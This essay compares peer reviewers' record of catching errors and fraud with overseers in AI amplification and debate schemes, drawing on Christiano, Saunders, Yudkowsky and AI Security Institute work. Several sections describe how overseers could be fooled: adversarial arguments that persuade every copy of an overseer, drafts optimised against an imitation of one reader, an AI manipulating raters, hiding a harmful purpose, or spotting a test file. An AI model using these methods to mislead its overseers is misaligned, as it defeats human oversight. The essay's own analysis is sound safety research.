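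Ought reviewed those nine false claims and found that in eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film had a political message and that Ebert was excited to see it spread. Neither gave the message as the reason for his excitement, which was actually about the film's artistic treatment of history. The person arguing against the claim could reply only with quotes, which couldn't show what was missing.

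Evidence spread across a review also caused trouble. A quote about "slumming brats" seemed to support the claim that a film's activists were at high school. Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, but it was hard to show this in a short quote. Ought suggested letting people explain their objections in their own words, but had not tested this.

Human judges have done better when one person follows the whole argument. At New York University in 2023, experienced debaters argued for opposite answers to questions about a story. The judges could see only the excerpts the debaters chose, and they picked the right answer 84% of the time. This is encouraging for using debate to supervise AI, but it doesn't show that the work can be divided among many judges. Ought has since turned to AI models, and in 2022 it released software for writing programs in which language models do the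 small tasks.

### When a wrong answer passes upward

A tree with one overseer at the top, ten below and 100 below those has 111 overseers. If each gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and any wrong answer spoils the result, the tree fails 1 − 0.99^111 = 67% of the time. In practice some mistakes won't matter and the overseers above will notice others. But Christiano and colleagues found that even in their puzzles accuracy fell slightly with each level, because each answer depended on several others being right.

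Christiano's proposed remedy, reliability amplification, replaces each overseer with a small group. Three overseers discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and they vote for the answers they approve of. If they fail independently 1% of the time and two good overseers can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only about 0.03% of the time, and the whole tree fails about 3% of the time. This takes at least three times as much work, plus the time for discussion. It also works only if good overseers recognise each other's good answers and a bad one isn't much cleverer than the others.

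Christiano is mainly thinking of an overseer who occasionally stops trying to help, not one who makes honest mistakes. Voting can make honest mistakes more frequent if they are already common. If three overseers each miss an error 71% of the time, as the BMJ's referees did on average, a majority will miss it 80% of the time. To catch such errors, a tree would need to act on a single objection, which would mean accepting more false alarms.

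Voting has worked very well for AI models on some tasks. The note *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes a 2025 system called MAKER that used votes among independent samples to complete a million steps without an error. Each checker only has to be more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. If checkers approve 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, about 540 independent votes are enough to distinguish right answers from wrong ones 99% of the time. According to the note, independence is the hardest condition for language models to meet. MAKER's steps also had definite right answers, but it is much harder to judge whether a trial supports its conclusion.

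### A text that misleads every copy

Voting doesn't help against an adversarial input, a text that makes anyone who reads it answer wrongly. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a clever argument that persuades an overseer to sabotage the work. If ten copies of that overseer read the argument, it would persuade all ten.

In the migraine example, the authors might add a fluent paragraph on why a coin toss at midnight is the fairest method. If it convinces the overseer who reads it, the top overseer is told only that no doctor could influence the treatment. The AI model then learns from the wrong verdict and may repeat it in the next round. This can happen without a dishonest author, because an AI that writes thousands of drafts and keeps the one overseers like best may produce such a paragraph by accident.

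Christiano's answer is security amplification, which breaks up each input until no overseer reads anything complicated enough to be an attack. He measures complexity by imagining a sensible person who makes up questions at random. If that person would produce question Q with probability µ(Q), its complexity is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

A question with a one-in-a-million chance of coming up has a complexity of about 20 bits. A part is simpler than the original question if it could have come from many different questions. "When did this event happen?" might come from asking whether the event caused the Great Depression, or from asking whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If every question has 16 parts, each part must lose about five bits, so that it could equally well have come from 32 different questions. Christiano doesn't think this is the right definition and expects to find a better one.

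The argument also requires the simplest questions to be safe. *Universality and security amplification* estimates that ten people could write about two million test questions a year, and that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as choosing questions at random. A year's work could therefore find as many attacks as testing 100 million random questions. Christiano would trust a careful overseer with 100 million possible inputs, but not with 10^30.

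### Overseers who read a few words

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, works out how little such an overseer could read. A limit of 10^8 to 10^30 possible inputs allows 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or a grey image of 6 to 24 pixels. The overseer couldn't read the paragraph on randomisation all at once. They would have to ask what decided the treatment, when it happened and who knew the result, and they couldn't see the answers together if these were too long.

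With so few possible inputs, we could in principle list the person's answer to each one and replace the person with the list. Saunders points out that if you doubt that copies of such a list could do a task, you should also doubt that these overseers could. For them to succeed, people would have to work out in advance how to reason in tiny steps, whereas an overseer with a whole document and a day to read it can use common sense. The second kind of overseer is easier to imagine and test, but also easier to attack.

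Overseers who read only a few words lose any skill they can't explain. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, suggested translation as an example, since a translator may know how a sentence should sound without being able to say why. Christiano accepts that translation quality would fall, and that after enough rounds the system might only be able to recommend a dictionary. A specialist's feeling that a graph looks wrong could disappear in the same way.

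Christiano hopes the system could learn such skills from people outside the tree. Wei Dai (2018) objects in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that an attack could also corrupt outside experts who see large pieces of text, while experts who see only small pieces can't pass on everything they know. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that splitting up inputs can't work by itself, though he still found the general approach plausible.

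Christiano's best example of a skill that might survive is recognising a picture. Saunders quotes his account of a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows. One says it's a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends that with a claim about the lines around one ear, and so on until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano had played three rounds and thought an honest debater would win quite easily. A missing statement in a medical paper would be harder to settle this way, because the judge couldn't check for it by looking in one place.

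## Where does the comparison between referees and overseers fail?

A referee and an overseer in an amplification tree both judge text written by others. The overseer's task would usually be easier, because the question is narrower and other overseers can help. It could also be riskier, because the text may come from a process that has tried thousands of versions on a copy of the same overseer. The referees' scores may therefore underestimate overseers in some respects and overestimate them in others.

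### One question instead of a whole paper

A referee with a whole manuscript has to decide what to check. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested reviewers for whom someone else had made that decision. They gave a short online course and an online form to 119 students and early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial, and had each check one manuscript.

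The form listed what the manuscript should report on eight subjects, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred. The novices also compared the trial's main outcome with the one its authors had registered in advance. They were supposed to finish within 30 minutes. To compare the novices with the journals' own referees, Chauvin and colleagues checked the novices' answers and everything the referees had written about the same manuscripts in the first round of review against the judgement of two experts.

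| | Novices with the form | The journals' referees |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items they flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items they wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Switched main outcomes they flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged main outcomes they wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

The journals' referees complained about complete items slightly more often than about incomplete ones, so their complaints didn't indicate what was missing. But nobody had told them to check this list, and the study counted any item a referee didn't mention as approved. The 20% therefore mostly measures what referees think to mention, and the BMJ's 29% may partly measure that too. An overseer with a specific question could do much better than either figure suggests.

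Some of the improvement came from a greater readiness to object. For switched outcomes, the novices' d′, which measures how well people distinguish flawed items from sound ones regardless of how readily they object, works out at about 1.0, against 0.8 for the referees. False alarms would also be a bigger problem if flaws were rare. If only one item in 100 were incomplete, people who flagged items at the novices' rates would raise about 45 false objections for every correct one.

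The form also depended on an existing standard for reporting trials, written by people who knew what authors tend to leave out. An overseer checking a new kind of AI-written plan might have no such standard. And a standard isn't enough if people can ignore it, as the emailed reminders at seven journals suggest.

### Expecting the text to be wrong

Journals usually presume that authors are honest. Miyakawa (2020), in *No raw data, no science*, calls this a "trust-me" system and wants to replace it. The designers of an amplification tree could warn every overseer that a text may be wrong or even hostile, a warning that ordinary referees don't get.

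Overseers may miss errors even when warned to expect them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up.

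After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for the right ones. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74%. The first group could have got 75% by accepting every suggestion, so roughly 1,700 hours of checking did not improve on trusting the AI.

Some people said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. A failed search justifies a little more confidence, but only if it would probably have found a mistake if there were one. Experts judged that just 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

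These were laypeople working outside their fields with an old model, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker when checking is easier. The participants were also warned about ordinary mistakes, not deliberate deception. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that referees would have caught much more if somebody had told them to be suspicious.

### Paid and trained checkers

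AI companies can pay overseers, while most referees work for nothing. Paying referees seems to make them faster but not better. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues) reports a trial at *Critical Care Medicine*, which offered referees $250 in alternating fortnights. With the offer, 49.8% of invitations led to a review, compared with 42.2% without it, and the reviews arrived about a day sooner. Editors rated 205 of the reviews and found no difference in quality.

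Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* describes a journal that pays reviewers £220 per manuscript, but only if their reviews are on time and good enough. The journal's average review time fell from more than seven weeks to just over five working days.

Neither journal counted errors, so a bonus for each real flaw found might still help. But OpenAI's contractors were paid too, and they caught fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. Training helped the BMJ's referees find about one more of the nine errors. Chauvin's novices did much better after a short course, but they also had the form, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the course.

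### Asking for the evidence, or refusing to answer

An overseer can ask further questions before answering. Referees can also do this in principle, but in *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review*, about one in six of the editors who would support a request for raw data wanted a compelling reason first.

Asking for raw data can be very effective. As editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, Miyakawa requested it for 41 manuscripts, mostly because the results looked too good to be true. Authors withdrew 21 of them without sending any data. Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient, and in seven of these cases the data didn't match the paper. Only one manuscript went on to referees.

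Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed. But he also asked for exact p-values and corrections for multiple tests, which may have put off some honest authors. Most authors sent their data when *Anaesthesia* asked, so Miyakawa's choice of suspicious manuscripts probably explains much of the difference in response.

Fourteen of Miyakawa's 40 failed manuscripts later appeared in other journals. An overseer who refuses to approve an answer has a similar problem if the system can just submit another version. The refusal protects users only if it counts against the answer or if somebody investigates. An overseer who refuses too often would also make the tree useless.

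An overseer's freedom to ask for more evidence is most useful when the evidence comes from somewhere the AI doesn't control. A request for laboratory images can reveal that an experiment never took place, because a careless fraud may have none to send. But an AI asked for the data behind its own claim may be able to invent a convincing spreadsheet in seconds.

### Help from other overseers

A referee with two hours can't redo every calculation, but a tree can give each one to a different overseer, which removes much of the time pressure that referees face. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper on using AI to do safety research, that this helps less with questions of judgement. One such question is how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to another. Splitting up the work is useful if these questions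 are easier than the original one, but nobody has established that they are for this kind of research.

Combining the answers can also go wrong even when every answer is reasonable. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the 20% is instead the chance that an assumption shared by all ten is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. An overseer who sees ten favourable verdicts but not the studies can't tell which case applies.

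### Writing for one known reader

Authors seldom know who their referees will be, and they get few chances to practise on them. The grievance-studies hoaxers made 48 submissions. If one draft in 10,000 would fool a particular reader, 48 random drafts would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. A program that tested 30,000 drafts on an accurate imitation of that reader would have a 95% chance of finding one. It could do this without being clever or malicious, by keeping the draft that the imitation rates highest.

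Training on human approval can have the same effect. Suppose an AI makes 100 kinds of mistake equally often, and its reviewers notice 90 of them. Training removes those 90. The AI now makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 90% to zero, even though they are as careful as before. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to make the remaining errors in AI research harder to catch than human errors.

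A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate in use. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also from the UK AI Security Institute, makes this point about debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Trained debaters might steer the argument towards questions that people rarely meet and usually get wrong.

The post proposes a partial remedy. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, may overrule a small share of the human's answers. Alice can then win only if her argument holds up despite that many human errors. But nobody knows how large the share should be, or which set of questions to measure it on. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to raise the share until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. That would give the most protection that still allows progress,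 but it might not be enough.

Using many overseers doesn't solve this problem if they are copies of one person. Human referees share some blind spots, but a second referee may at least have different training or dislike the argument. A tree could restore some variety by imitating several different people. One advantage of copies over referees is that designers can test the same copy on millions of questions before relying on it.

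### Knowing the field and seeing the whole

Referees know which mistakes are common in their field, partly because they have made some themselves. AI systems may make mistakes that no human researcher would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test to see whether another model is scheming, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the other model can see the file name, it can detect the test, and a reviewer may not think to check for this.

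A referee can also compare distant parts of a paper, though many fail to do so. At *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle found that three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or height changed. He noticed only when he reviewed the three spreadsheets together while writing up his study. An overseer who saw only one spreadsheet, or one column of it, could not have noticed the overlap unless another overseer asked for the comparison.

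### Correcting mistakes later

Peer review doesn't have to catch everything, because readers can correct a paper after publication. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They eventually gave up this idea because of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory.

Such corrections are often slow. Most of the SCIgen papers that Cabanac and Labbé found were still available years later. But a bad paper usually does limited harm before it is corrected, whereas people may act on an AI's answer at once. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with an AI's answer to whether a new AI is safe to release. If that answer is wrong, the new AI may do serious damage before anyone learns of the mistake. A city that asks an AI for a transport plan, by contrast, still has time to find the errors before it builds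 anything.

Amplification also trains a model on the overseers' answers. Random mistakes can partly cancel out in training if the right answer is still the most common one, but a mistake that every copy makes will not.

### Missing a flaw and causing harm

A referee who fails has usually missed something. An overseer can miss things too, but a text might also persuade them to give a harmful answer, which the planted-error experiments never tested. A referee who misses seven errors out of nine may still be much harder to talk into sabotage than a brilliant proofreader.

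Overseers can also cause harm when they all mean well. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that one question in the tree asks what the user wants, and the answer describes the user's values. The next question asks which action would best satisfy those values. Both questions seem innocent, but together they can make the system pursue a flawed description of the user's values as hard as it can. Christiano concludes that overseers need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that common sense won't be enough.

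Peer review has a mild parallel. Stapel's co-authors said that referees had asked them to leave out awkward results. But those referees were following a bad habit, and nobody had manipulated them into it.

### How worried should designers be?

Most worryingly, referees missed serious errors, such as the migraine paper's unsupported conclusion, even when nobody had tailored the text to fool them. An AI trained to win approval could learn to exploit such lapses without having an explanation for them.

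Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to build superhuman AI, made a similar argument in a published exchange with Christiano. He expected a system much smarter than its overseers, trained to get high ratings from them, to find ways to manipulate them. He also doubted that the overseers' good intentions would carry over to the whole tree. If each person works for one day and understands only a small piece, together they could carry out a plan that none of them understands, so none would know to stop it.

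Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning people can produce a harmful result. His plan is to start with weak systems that aren't pursuing anything harmful, and to combine them without adding any new pressure toward harm. He expected imperfect imitations of people to make many mistakes, but hoped to arrange for these to make the system less capable rather than hostile. On this view, the referees' record is mainly a reason to doubt how useful amplification would be, and is little evidence about whether it would be safe.

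The referees in this record also mostly worked alone on a whole paper, which amplification is meant to avoid. Chauvin's results suggest that changing the task can greatly change the detection rate. A designer could reasonably ignore the BMJ's 29% and test overseers on the questions they would get.

But Christiano's plan can't completely separate mistakes from safety. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly sends phone signals. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. Christiano answered that a smarter overseer, with some view of the AI's internal workings, would have to recognise when an action had a harmful purpose. If this proved impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

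Recognising a hidden purpose is a detection task, so the referees' record is relevant to safety here. It suggests that designers shouldn't rely on a person reading the finished text. It is also somewhat encouraging about Christiano's answer, because at *Anaesthesia* access to each patient's data seemed to matter far more than how carefully an editor read the manuscript. Seeing an AI's internal workings might help overseers in a similar way, if they can interpret what they see.

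### A coin toss, a dog park and a copied spreadsheet

The midnight coin toss in the migraine paper is a good reason to discount the record, since an overseer given the right question would probably catch it. Chauvin's form did not include that question. It covered whether authors had described their method fully, not whether the method was any good, so a clear description of the coin toss could pass. But if the authors had tailored a defence of the method to that particular overseer, the record would be too optimistic.

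The dog-park hoax is a less clear case. One overseer could check whether the number of dogs was plausible, and another could check whether the author existed. A tree of overseers making these checks would probably have done better than the referees.

If the observations had been real, though, the tree would have had to decide whether people's reactions to dogs mating reveal anything about how they think about sexual violence. Smaller questions might clarify that argument but wouldn't settle it, and copies of a sympathetic reader would probably all accept it. The hoaxers also improved their papers by studying referees' comments, and a search process could do the same thing faster. The hoax gives designers more reason to worry than the coin toss does.

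Whether overseers catch fraud depends on what they can see. *Anaesthesia* published one trial in March 2019, after Carlisle had edited it through five revisions without seeing the patients' data. The journal asked for the data that same month and received a spreadsheet with 536 rows and 91 columns. When Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he saw that segments had been copied many times.

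A tree could sort that spreadsheet in every possible way and check for repeats each time, which no referee would do. But a better forger could generate data without repeats. The overseers would then need to contact the hospital. If they could only question the AI that wrote the report, they would be in the same position as Schön's referees. So the finding that readers can't detect good fraud from a manuscript applies almost unchanged to an overseer without outside evidence.

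### Which way each difference cuts

The second column shows who has the easier task.

| Difference | Advantage | Effect on the findings about referees |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow question instead of a whole paper | Overseer, if someone knows what to ask | Makes the 25% to 34% detection rates too pessimistic, but suggests more false alarms |
| A warning that the text may be wrong or hostile | Overseer, perhaps slightly | Slightly weakens the evidence from frauds that relied on trust |
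| Pay and training | Overseer, slightly | Leaves the detection rates almost unchanged |
| Freedom to ask questions, demand data or decline | Overseer, if the evidence comes from outside the AI | Weakens the evidence from fraud |
| Help from other overseers | Overseer, if their mistakes are unrelated | Makes lack of time less important |
| A text optimised for one known reader | Referee | Makes average detection rates too optimistic and the hoaxes more relevant |
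| Copies with the same blind spots | Referee | Removes most of the benefit of adding reviewers |
| Knowledge of the field and a view of the whole paper | Referee | Makes missing statements and scattered contradictions a bigger concern |
| Time to correct mistakes later | Referee | Makes each missed error more costly |
| The risk of being led into a harmful answer | Referee | None, because the experiments didn't measure it |
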